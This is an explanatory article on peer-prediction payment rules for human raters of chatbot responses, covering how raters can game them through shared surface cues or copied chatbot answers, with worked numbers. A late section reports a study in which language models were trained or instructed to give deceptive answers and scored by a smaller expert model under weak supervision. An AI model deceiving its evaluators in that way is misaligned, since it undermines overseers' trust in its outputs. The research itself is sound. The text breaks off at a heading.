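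For honest raters, the average score is p_o − p_e, the numerator of Cohen's kappa. In both tables from the first section, Ines and Omar agreed on 80% of comparisons. Their average score would be 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on the balanced table but only about 0.01 on the lopsided one.

A rater who thinks a comment is abusive averages 0.446 − 0.115 = 0.33 by saying so and 0.554 − 0.885 = −0.33 by answering "not abusive". A rater who thinks a comment is harmless averages only 0.04 by saying so, because "not abusive" usually matches another rater's answer but does so nearly as often on unrelated comments.

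Dasgupta and Ghosh also let raters choose how much effort to make. In their model, a rater who makes no effort is right half the time, as if tossing a coin. One who makes a full effort reaches their own maximum accuracy, which can differ from person to person. If both answers are equally common and errors are independent, a rater who is right with probability p and a peer who is right with probability m give an average score of:

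(2p − 1)(2m − 1) / 2

With peers who are right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time averages 0.24, one who is right 80% of the time averages 0.18, and one who tosses a coin averages zero. If the peers toss coins, a rater averages zero however hard they work, so everyone tossing coins is still an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty give every rater at least as much as any other equilibrium. Full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium if there is also some chance, however small, that each item has a trustworthy rater who is right more than half the time. The buyer doesn't need to know who that rater is.

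With three or more answers, raters can sometimes earn more by blurring distinctions. Suppose two honest raters classify comments as abusive, rude or fine, with these results:

| | Peer: abusive | Peer: rude | Peer: fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: abusive | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Rater: rude | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Rater: fine | 3% | 10% | 47% |

The two raters agree on 62% of comments, and chance agreement is 44.5%, so their average score is the difference, 0.175. If both instead said "rude" whenever they saw something abusive, they would agree on 74% of comments, chance agreement would be 52%, and their average score would rise to 0.22.

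Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, designed correlated agreement to remove this advantage. The buyer first calculates, for every pair of answers x and y:

Δ(x, y) = P(rater says x and peer says y) − P(rater says x) × P(peer says y)

The rule counts two answers as agreeing if Δ is positive, meaning they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance. The score is again agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items. In the table, "abusive" and "rude" occur together 6% of the time, more than the 3.75% expected by chance, so they count as agreeing. Honest raters now average 0.22, the same as raters who blur the two categories.

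Raters don't lose pay by blurring answers either. Someone who thinks a comment is abusive averages 0.40 by answering "abusive" or "rude", and −0.40 by answering "fine". According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the rule is strictly truthful if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative Δs, but "abusive" and "rude" have the same pattern here. In general, Shnayder and colleagues' rule guarantees what they call "informed truthfulness", which means that no set of strategies pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking.

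The buyer needs to know only the sign of each Δ. Another version of the rule estimates the signs from answers to many items, which weakens the guarantee slightly. All these multi-item rules treat the items as interchangeable before anyone has read them. A buyer who mixed poems with tax questions might use a peer's answer about a poem to estimate chance agreement on a tax question, even though the two kinds of item normally get different answers.

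### What the payments have in common

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a more general approach by Kong and Schoenebeck, which pays raters according to mutual information. This measures how much one person's answers tell you about another's. The best-known version is:

I = sum over all pairs of answers of P(x, y) × ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Mutual information is zero if the two people's answers are unrelated, and it is 0.049 for honest raters in the two-answer comment example. The method of Miller and colleagues gives the same number, because honest raters average −0.308 under it, while someone who always forecast the base rate of 11.5% would average −0.357. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score of p_o − p_e corresponds to another version of mutual information, which adds up absolute differences instead of logarithms.

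The general argument for honesty is that raters can't add information about the item by distorting what they saw. If a rater answers "not abusive" on a random half of the comments they think are abusive, their average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule falls from 0.076 to 0.038. The argument assumes that raters can't coordinate using other information, such as the order of the items.

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels mean. If all the raters swap "abusive" and "not abusive", each rater's answers predict the others' just as well as before. Chen and Feng cite a proof by Kong and Schoenebeck that no rule can pay more for honest answers than for swapped ones unless the buyer already knows something about how common each signal is.

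These rules therefore pay for information about peers' answers, which may be wrong. Suppose 60% of raters misread a harmless joke as abuse. The peer truth serum pays an average of 0.60 × 8.70 = 5.22 for "abusive" and 0.40 × 1.13 = 0.45 for the correct answer. The wrong answer earns more because it predicts the other raters' answers better.

A minority answer can earn more than a majority answer, but only when it is more common on that item than the rule's benchmark. The Bayesian truth serum's benchmark is how common raters predicted the answer would be on that item. The peer truth serum and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule use how common the answer is across items. Suppose 30% of peers call a response wrong, and raters normally say this about 10% of responses. The peer truth serum pays an average of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.00 for "wrong" and 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 for "right". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays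 an average of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 for "wrong" and 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 for "right". A rater who is alone in saying "wrong" earns nothing from the peer truth serum and averages −0.10 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, even if the response is wrong.

If the software shuffles the responses in a preference comparison, A and B are each preferred about half the time, so both answers have about the same benchmark. The peer truth serum then pays 2 for any match, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays 1 for a match minus an average of 0.5. Both rules become output agreement with different constants, so an answer that 30% of peers give always pays less than one that 70% give. The Bayesian truth serum can still pay more for the minority answer, because raters make a separate prediction for each pair.

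### Rules built for comparisons

Chen and Feng point out that comparisons aren't interchangeable items in any case. If people prefer response X to Y and Y to Z, they will probably prefer X to Z, so the answers to different questions are related. Their bonus-penalty payment makes use of this relationship. Suppose Ines compares X with Y, Omar compares Z with Y, and a third rater compares Z with X. If Ines prefers X to Y, then Z should have a better chance of beating Y than of beating X. Her payment is:

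Payment = 2 × ([1 if her answer agrees with Omar's] − [1 if it agrees with the third rater's])

"Agrees" here means that both raters preferred the first response named in their pair, or both preferred the second. If Ines chooses X, she is paid as follows:

| Omar: Z against Y | Third rater: Z against X | Ines's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Z wins | Z loses | +2 |
| Z wins | Z wins | 0 |
| Z loses | Z loses | 0 |
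| Z loses | Z wins | −2 |

Nobody else has to judge Ines's pair, so there may be no majority for her to match. She earns the bonus when the three answers fit a single ranking with Z between X and Y.

Suppose that all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely. Raters choose the better of two responses 70% of the time when the two are adjacent in the ranking, and 85% of the time when they are the top and bottom. If Ines finds X better than Y, the chance that Omar prefers Z to Y is 56.7%, and the chance that the third rater prefers Z to X is 43.3%. She averages 2 × (0.567 − 0.433) = 0.27 by answering honestly and −0.27 by reversing her answer. If everyone always picks the first response named, her bonus and penalty cancel.

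Chen and Feng assume strong stochastic transitivity, which the 70% and 85% figures satisfy. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X must beat Z more often than X beats Y or Y beats Z. The responses must also seem equally good before anyone has read them. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, though reversing every answer pays the same. Chen and Feng also show that, when one peer is always more likely than another to share a rater's signal, bonus-penalty payment is the only type of payment that makes strict honesty an equilibrium.

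Transitivity could fail if people judge different pairs by different standards, for example if X beats Y on accuracy, Y beats Z on clarity, and Z beats X on tone. The supplier also has to arrange the comparisons in connected groups of three. Chen and Feng show that this takes at most six times as many comparisons as the original list. For chatbot responses, these groups would normally require at least three responses to the same prompt.

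Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement for the same kind of data. Their model includes both effort and honesty, and makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward modeling. They define three properties that a good rule should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. The names suggest that answering without information shouldn't be an equilibrium, that honesty should be an equilibrium in some sense, and that effort should be rewarded. They "hope to prove" that their framework can satisfy all three properties, so this is a conjecture.

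### When a rater only has to clear a bar

Most of these guarantees are about average pay. They assume that an extra point is worth the same to a rater whatever their current score. That's reasonable if the supplier pays for every point, but many suppliers suspend or remove people who fall below a threshold. A rater who only wants to keep the job cares about the chance of clearing that threshold, and answering honestly can lower that chance even when it raises their average score.

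Suppose a supplier scores raters on 20 comments using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compares each answer with a peer's answers to the other 19, and drops anyone who scores below zero. Someone who always answers "not abusive" scores exactly zero and keeps the job. Honest raters average 0.076, but about one in five will score below zero, because each rater typically flags only two or three of the 20 comments and sometimes the two raters flag none of the same ones. A cutoff slightly above zero would exclude the rater who always gives the same answer, but 35% of honest raters would also fail.

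The share of honest raters who score below zero depends on the task. If raters choose between two shuffled responses and agree 73% of the time, only about 2% of honest raters would score below zero on 20 items.

Requiring a high score for a bonus can favor a different dishonest strategy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the peer truth serum pays the most for a match on the rarest answer. In the comment example, an honest rater has a 5.1% chance of receiving the maximum of 8.70 on a given comment, compared with 11.5% for someone who always answers "abusive". Honesty still has the higher average payment, 1.37 against 1, but someone who needs a very high score to win a bonus might prefer to always answer "abusive".

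Zhang and colleagues therefore require a stronger property, stochastic dominance. If a rater's peers are honest, being honest must make the rater at least as likely to reach the threshold as any other strategy would, whatever threshold the supplier chooses. This makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. Zhang and colleagues find that output agreement, the peer truth serum and correlated agreement don't have this property without strong assumptions.

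A lottery can provide it. The buyer converts a score S into a probability:

λ = (S − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The rater wins one point with probability λ and otherwise gets nothing. Because there are only two possible results, the strategy with the highest average score is also the one most likely to win. But a single win or loss is a poor measure of the rater's work. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the items into separate groups, holding a lottery for each, and averaging the results.

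Even then, the lotteries add a lot of noise. On 100 comments, Dasgupta and Ghosh's original score would place an honest rater above someone who always answers "not abusive" about 99% of the time. If the supplier divides the comments into 50 pairs and holds a lottery for each, the honest rater wins 53.8% of lotteries on average and the other wins 50%. The honest rater wins more lotteries than the other only about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half.

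For questions with two answers, Zhang and colleagues propose another rule, enforced agreement. The buyer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a rater gives one answer too often, the software randomly switches some of those answers before scoring them for agreement. Suppose the buyer requires 12 "abusive" answers on 100 comments. An honest rater who gives exactly 12 will match a peer on 87.0 comments on average. Someone who always answers "not abusive" would match on 88.5 under ordinary output agreement, but on only 79.3 after the software switches 12 answers at random.

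Enforced agreement has the stronger property if a peer is most likely to give each answer when the rater's own signal matches that answer. The required numbers of each answer don't have to be close to the true proportions. If the buyer demanded 50 of each, the honest rater would still get more matches, about 54 to 50. With three or more possible answers, enforced agreement loses the stronger property.

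Chen, Feng and colleagues say in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) that rankings don't need switching or lotteries. Their method gives a rater one point for each pair of items that a peer ranks in the same order, and subtracts one for each pair the peer ranks in the opposite order. If Ines ranks three responses X, Y, Z and Omar ranks them X, Z, Y, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

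This method simply pays raters for agreeing, yet Chen and colleagues prove that it has the stronger property under certain conditions. The items must be interchangeable before anyone sees them, so that no pair has an expected order. Each rater's impression must also be more likely to match the true order than to reverse it. A rater who prefers X to Y should then expect a peer to do the same more often than not. The abusive comments didn't meet the first condition because "not abusive" was the more likely answer from the start.

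If raters see different subsets of the items, Chen and colleagues score each rater against one randomly chosen peer, because adding up agreement with several peers can bring back the threshold problem. In their example, Ines ranks three items and believes the order is 1, 2, 3. One accurate peer compares items 1 and 2, another compares items 1 and 3, and a careless peer compares items 2 and 3. If Ines reports her real belief and item 1 is actually the worst, she will disagree with both accurate peers. If she reports 2, 1, 3 instead, she will disagree with both only if the true order is 3, 1, 2, which she considers less likely. The false report lowers her average score but also reduces her chance of getting the worst possible score.

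Raters could still agree to submit the same fixed ranking and score as well as honest ones. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each rater, so that "the first one" refers to different responses. They prove that, with this precaution, no set of strategies pays more than honesty, and only reversing every ranking pays as much. The proof also assumes that raters' impressions are independent of each other given the true quality of the responses. This assumption fails if both raters follow the same surface cue.

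## Whether peer prediction rewards checking or shared shortcuts

Peer prediction pays raters according to how much their answers help predict their peers' answers. If every rater notices the same surface cue, an answer based on that cue strongly predicts what the others will say. Peer prediction can therefore pay raters both for checking and for following the cue.

In the running example, the cue is right on 90% of items and checking costs 0.02. If 30% of peers check, as before (q = 0.3), a cue-follower matches a peer on 97% of items, and a checker does so on 93%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts chance agreement, which is 50% for both raters if left and right are equally common. The cue-follower then averages 0.47 and the checker 0.43, so the cue-follower still scores higher, as under output agreement. Checking is still worth its cost only if more than 60% of peers check.

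All but one of the rules put the cue-follower ahead:

| Average score at q = 0.3, before the cost of checking | Cue-follower | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian truth serum | −0.08 | 0.18 |

(A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

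Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than full effort, but they assume that a rater who makes no effort only guesses. Here, that rater can use the cue. Raters average 0.50 if nobody checks, and 0.50 minus the cost of checking if everybody does.

The Bayesian truth serum favors checkers because raters also predict their peers' answers. Suppose the pool is large and raters know how reliable the cue is and how many peers check. On an item with a misleading cue, 30% of raters give the correct answer, but cue-followers predicted that only 3% would disagree with the cue. The correct answer is much more common than predicted, so it scores 1.61, while the majority's wrong answer scores −0.23. This advantage depends on accurate predictions and many raters per item. With only three raters, there is a 34% chance that none of them checks. Everyone scores zero whether the whole pool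 checks or nobody does, so raters are still better off if nobody checks, because they save the effort.

### When a cue looks like a judgment

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown develop this objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their example is students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort but gives a student a high-quality signal. With no effort, a student can also get a low-quality signal from a glance, such as the essay's length or the number of grammatical mistakes. In their basic model, every student sees the same low-quality signal, and it is unrelated to the essay's quality.

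Their first results concern "universal" payment rules, which work for any group of three or more raters and don't require the buyer to know how the signals are distributed. Such a rule uses only the raters' reports. Suppose a surface cue follows exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgments, both in how common each answer is and in how often raters agree. If all the raters report the cue, their reports look just like careful ones, so the rule has to pay the same for them. Since reporting the cue takes no effort, every rater is better off than if they had all worked carefully.

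This proves that every universal rule fails in some setting, but not that every rule fails on every task. Suppose raters interpret the cue differently, so that two cue-followers agree on only 80% of items. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters average 0.30 if everyone follows the cue and 0.48, after subtracting the cost of checking, if everyone checks. So the objection is strongest for cues that everyone interprets the same way, such as length, and weaker for cues that people interpret differently, such as tone.

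### Adding spot checks

A buyer can also have a trusted expert re-judge a random sample of each rater's work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two payment schemes that score the sampled answers against the expert's. For the remaining answers, one scheme pays by peer prediction and the other pays a flat amount.

It might seem that peer prediction would reduce the number of spot checks needed, because it makes use of the unsampled answers too. In the running example, this depends on the peers. If the expert is always right, a checker averages 0.50 on sampled items and a cue-follower 0.40. With flat pay for the rest, checking covers its cost once the expert samples 20% of items, whatever the other raters do. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the rest, the necessary share varies:

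| Share of peers who check | Spot checks needed, flat pay for the rest | Spot checks needed, peer prediction for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% or more | 20% | 0% |

When most peers follow the cue, scoring an item against a peer discourages checking, and spot checks have to offset that. When most peers check, peer prediction saves the buyer money. Larger payments reduce the need for spot checks much more under the flat scheme. If the buyer multiplies all scores by five, the flat scheme needs spot checks on only 4% of items, but peer prediction still needs them on 52% if nobody else checks.

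Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two minimum rates of spot checks. The first is the rate needed to make careful, honest work a rater's best strategy under flat pay, whatever anyone else does. The second is the rate needed to make it the best equilibrium for every rater under peer prediction. They prove that the second rate is never lower than the first for any of the universal rules they examined. The two can be equal, and in the running example both are 20%. When the expert samples 20% of items, raters paid by peer prediction average 0.48 whether they all check or all follow the cue. But following the cue remains an equilibrium until the expert samples 60%.

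The theorem requires that, if there were no spot checks and careful work took no effort, following the cue would be an equilibrium and better for raters than the honest one. To show that existing rules meet this condition, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the cue suggests each possible answer equally often. They also assume that the buyer chooses items for spot checks without looking at the raters' answers, and cares only about reducing the number of checks, not about how much raters earn. The last assumption fits a teacher awarding grades better than a company paying wages.

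### Subtracting what the cue reveals

A buyer who knows the cue can remove the reward for following it with a simple change to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule: estimating chance agreement only from other items with the same cue. When the cue is "left", a cue-follower always answers "left". At q = 0.3, a peer agrees 97% of the time, both on the same item and on other items with that cue, so the cue-follower scores 0.97 − 0.97 = 0. A checker agrees with a peer on 93% of items, but would agree on only 87.6% if their answers were unrelated apart from the cue, so the checker scores 0.93 − 0.876 = 0.054.

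Information theory gives the same ranking. Once the buyer knows the cue, the only uncertainty is whether it is misleading, which happens on 10% of items. The uncertainty about an event with probability p, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If all peers check, a checker knows exactly what a peer will answer, which removes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty. At q = 0.3, a peer departs from the cue on 3% of items, so the uncertainty about the peer's answer is H(0.03) = 0.194 bits. When the cue is right, the checker knows the peer will follow it. On the 10% of items where the cue is misleading, the checker knows only that the peer has a 30% chance of departing from it, which leaves H(0.3) = 0.881 bits. The checker's answers therefore provide an average of 0.194 − 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.106 bits per item about the peer's answer.

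| Share of peers who check | Cue-follower, in bits or points | Checker, in bits | Checker, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.469 | 0.180 |

At one unit of pay per point, checking now covers its cost once 11% of peers check, down from 60%. Paying ten times as much lowers the threshold to about 1%. Under output agreement, no payment could lower it below 50%.

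The new rule also pays for well-founded disagreement. At q = 0.3, a rater who corrects a misleading cue earns an average of 0.27 on that item, while one who follows it averages −0.27. Disagreeing with the cue at random earns nothing on average, because it is unrelated to when a peer will disagree.

But if no other rater checks, a correct dissenter also earns nothing. No peer gives the dissenter's answer on that item or on any other item with the same cue, so the score is 0 − 0, and it is still an equilibrium for nobody to check. The change lets a careful minority earn more than the majority if there are enough careful raters to be compared with one another.

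### Asking for the hurried answer too

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) designed payment rules on this principle in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. One of their examples asks which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who has looked this up can also predict that most others will say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck assume more generally that people who have more expertise, or make more effort, know what those with less would answer.

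A buyer can ask careful raters for the answer a hurried rater would give, as well as their own. For example, a student grading an essay might also report the grade it would get from someone who looked only at the grammar. The buyer sets a separate price for each level of effort. At each level, the buyer pays for the information a rater's reports give about a peer's signal beyond what the peer's lower-effort signals already give.

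In their worked example, ten graders can look at an essay's length, its writing and its quality. All of them see the length correctly, and their judgments are right 90% of the time about the writing and 70% about the quality. Good essays are well written 80% of the time. The table gives the information that a grader shares with a peer, calculated with natural logarithms instead of bits:

| What the grader looks at | All shared information | Information about the peer's quality judgment, beyond writing and length |
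|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.693 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.919 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.931 | 0.0115 |

If the buyer paid the same price for all shared information, a grader who judged the quality as well as the writing would earn only about 1% more than one who judged only the writing. If the buyer paid only for the last column, that grader would earn 2.8 times as much as one who judged only the writing.

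The amounts in the last column are so small that the price must be very high. The effort cost of judging quality is 5 for two of the ten graders and 10 for the other eight. The cheapest prices that make the first two judge quality are about 424 per unit of information about quality, 0.56 per unit for writing, and almost nothing for length. Those prices would also magnify mistakes. If a buyer overestimated a grader's information about quality by 0.005, the buyer would overpay the grader by about 2, when the full payment for careful work is only 5.

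The rule works only if at least two raters find the most careful work worthwhile, since each needs the other for comparison. It therefore doesn't suit a project with only one expert.

Kong and Schoenebeck suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds per essay and paying the others for what they add to those quick grades. A supplier of preference comparisons could try the same thing without first working out which surface cues matter. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to future work.

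A similar rule exists for written reviews. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, call it the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GSPPM. A language model estimates how likely a peer's review is, given the rater's review, and the score depends on the logarithm of that probability. The rule also takes into account a synopsis of the item, so reviewers don't earn extra for what the synopsis already reveals. If the peer is careful and honest, a careful and honest reviewer beats a hurried one by an average of at least:

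I(rater's careful review; peer's review | synopsis, rater's hurried impression) − ε′

A careful rater's guaranteed lead over someone who hasn't looked at the item is I(rater's careful review; peer's review | synopsis) − ε′. Here I is mutual information, the vertical bar means that the synopsis is already known, and ε′ allows for errors in the language model's forecasts.

The first guarantee doesn't help if a hurried impression predicts the peer's review almost as well as careful reading does. The rule also relies on the synopsis to cover the cues that raters share. A synopsis of a chatbot's answer would normally describe its content, so raters who all liked its confident tone could still earn something for saying so.

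### Answers copied from a chatbot

If raters submit a chatbot's verdicts, the shared cue is one that the buyer can measure, by putting the same questions to a chatbot.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues do this for multiple-choice work in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025). The buyer has a language model answer the items, groups the items by the model's answer, and applies Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement within each group. When there are only two possible responses, this is the conditional score from the running example, with the model's answer as the cue.

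The strongest guarantee covers every kind of cheating, including strategies that combine a rater's own judgment with the model's answer. It requires the buyer's copy of the model's answers to capture nearly all the information that cheaters' answers share with each other and with the truth. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this by asking each of five models the same questions three times. Even when all three sets of answers came from the same model, two shared information that the third didn't capture, so the requirement failed.

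A weaker guarantee covers raters who copy the model or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. It requires that, after accounting for the buyer's own set of model answers, honest answers share more information with each other than copied answers share with either honest answers or other copied answers. This generally held when the buyer used the same model as the copiers, but GPT-4 was an exception on preference comparisons. Two sets of its answers shared 0.256 on the paper's measure of information, compared with 0.225 for two human raters. Raters would therefore score higher if they all copied GPT-4 than if they all judged honestly.

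Zhang, Pang and colleagues then tested whether the score could identify cheaters. One dataset contained 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Another had 3,459 social media comments, which five Mechanical Turk workers each judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In each simulation, they replaced up to 20% of the raters with copiers of GPT-4, up to 20% with random guessers, and up to 20% with raters who gave the most common label on 90% of items. The table shows the chance that a genuine rater outscores a cheater, where 50% is no better than chance:

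| Scoring method | Preference comparisons, average | Preference comparisons, 10th percentile of simulations | Toxicity, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% | 89% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 68% | 41% | 85% |
| Correlated agreement, given GPT-4's answers | 85% | 77% | 91% |

On preference comparisons, the older methods sometimes ranked cheaters above genuine raters, while the new method almost never did. For toxicity, ordinary correlated agreement was nearly as good as the new method. In almost all cases, the new method beat ordinary correlated agreement even with the model's answers to only half the items.

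The cheaters were simulated, though, and the buyer used the same model they did. The study also treated all the original raters as honest, though some may have cheated. Since at most a fifth of raters copied GPT-4, a copier's peer was usually someone who hadn't. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if most raters used the same chatbot, where the exception for GPT-4 would matter more. When there are few copiers, or they all use different models, Dawid and Skene's method can work better.

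Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed the method for tasks where human judgment is the standard. They warn that it could reward the wrong answers if models become much better than people. All five models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. A rater who copies a model that is nearly always right would give the buyer accurate labels and still score close to zero. That low score is reasonable if the buyer wants to know what people prefer, but not if they want to know whether code works.

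### If the buyer has the wrong cue

Suppose a buyer thinks raters favor longer responses and subtracts the effect of length, but they actually follow a confident tone that is unrelated to length. The correction does nothing, and at q = 0.3 the scores are again 0.47 for a cue-follower and 0.43 for a checker. An imperfect record of the real cue helps somewhat. The next table assumes that the buyer's mistakes are unrelated to whether the cue is misleading:

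| Share of items on which the buyer has the right cue | Cue-follower | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.054 |
| 95% | 0.089 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| 80% | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.470 | 0.430 |

A checker scores higher once the buyer's record is right on about 83% of items, but the record has to be right on about 90% before the gain in score covers the cost of checking. Grades from hurried raters might be accurate enough for a cue like length, but they would be less useful if different raters followed different cues.

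The same problem arises in Zhang, Pang and colleagues' data. When the buyer's model differed from the one the raters copied, the copied answers often still shared a good deal of information with honest raters' answers. For buyers who don't know which model raters are using, the researchers suggest scoring each rater with several candidate models and keeping the lowest score. This could catch raters who copy any model on the list, but not those who use another model or follow some other cue.

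Raters could even agree on a cue that no buyer would think of, such as Kong and Schoenebeck's example of the third letter of the third word. Conditional scoring avoids the impossibility result only because the buyer supplies extra information about the cue. Without that information, the earlier objection applies again.

### Tests with people

Experiments on whether people answer honestly under peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully: Shaw and colleagues' Mechanical Turk experiment with the Bayesian truth serum, mentioned earlier; a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec on questionable research practices; and *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), by Faltings and colleagues. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, participants colluded on uninformative answers.

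The fourth study shows that equilibria in which nobody provides useful information occur in practice. The other three show that honest reporting is possible, but unless participants also had an easy cue to share, this isn't evidence against the objection that raters will agree by using shared shortcuts instead of checking. A direct test would need items whose obvious answer is sometimes wrong.

Burrell and Schoenebeck raise the separate question of whether a rule's scores reflect the quality of each person's work, which they call measurement integrity. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues say later research showed that measurement integrity corresponds exactly to a rule's sensitivity, which is how fast a rater's average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. They compared five rules, in versions that keep honesty the best strategy even when raters only need to pass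 a threshold. Output agreement was the most sensitive, and correlated agreement came fourth.

But in that model, a rater who makes no effort guesses at random. If raters can follow a shared cue instead, output agreement can rank them in the wrong order. At q = 0.3 on 100 items, output agreement ranks a checker above a cue-follower only about 10% of the time, while the conditional score does so more than 99% of the time. If raters also give the opposite of their intended answer 15% of the time, as in an earlier version of the example, output agreement gets the order right about 40% of the time and the conditional score about 69%. With the same error rate and 1,000 items, the conditional score would be right about 94% of the time. A supplier could therefore use the conditional score to set bonuses over a long project, but would often dismiss the wrong people if it relied on one week's work.

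### Tests with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after receiving a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert doesn't need the right answer and can be much smaller than the models it helps score.

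Qiu and colleagues ran a training experiment with about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge model about 50 times larger than the expert worked less well.

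With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. The reversal at one half resembles the running example, where a checker scores higher than a cue-follower only if more than half of the peers check.

A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, still favored honest models when two of the four models were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on other models' answers because it can't work out the solution itself, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more. They also tested whether honest models scored well only because their answers were similar. The smaller experts still did better when the participants came from different model families.

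The correlation between a topic's average score and its average accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where topics with higher scores tended to have less accurate answers. The theory requires models to start with similar beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that these beliefs are more similar in scientific subjects. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was never above 0.20. They point out that such correlations are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong, and the best judge model reached only 0.24.

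It's unclear how much of this would apply to human raters. The models' answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included their reasoning, which gives an expert far more information than a choice between A and B. Most of the deceptive models had instructions to deceive, and one had become misleading through ordinary training with human feedback. None of them had to choose between a laborious check and an easy answer that most of their peers would give.

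## Paying against answers that someone has verified

The conditional score subtracts what the cue reveals, but it still pays nothing to a rater who correctly disagrees with the others if none of them checks. To pay that rater, a buyer needs someone to verify the answer.

Several vendors already use gold questions, which do this for a small share of the work. Suppose the buyer in the running example stops paying for matches. Raters get a flat fee for each item, 5% of the items are gold questions, and each correct gold answer earns a bonus B. A rater who checks gets every gold question right. If the gold questions are a random sample of the work, a cue-follower gets 10% of them wrong, so checking raises average pay per item by:

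0.05 × 0.1 × B = 0.005B

Checking costs 0.02, so a rater gains by checking when B is more than 4, which is four times what output agreement paid for a match. This is true even if no other rater checks. The incentive is the same as with spot checks on 20% of items under flat pay, because the buyer verifies a quarter as many answers but pays four times as much for each.

The buyer can offer a smaller bonus by choosing gold questions on which the cue often misleads. If it misleads on half of them, checking is worthwhile for the rater when B exceeds 0.8, and a checker's bonuses then average 0.04 per item instead of 0.20. These questions also better distinguish checkers from cue-followers. With five gold questions in 100 items, a cue-follower has a 59% chance of getting all five right if the questions are chosen at random, but only a 3% chance if the cue misleads on half.

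But if the cue misleads on every gold question, a rater can earn every bonus by always contradicting it, without checking anything. That rater gets 90% of the ordinary items wrong.

| Share of gold questions with a misleading cue | B needed for checking to beat following the cue | B needed for checking to beat contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
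| 100% | 0.4 | no bonus is enough |

An even split needs the smallest bonus, but it takes work to assemble because an expert who checks items at random finds a misleading cue on only one in ten. The buyer can spread the cost of the expert's time by giving the same gold questions to many raters. But raters may learn to recognize the gold questions, which weakens their incentive to check everything else.

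### Choosing gold questions

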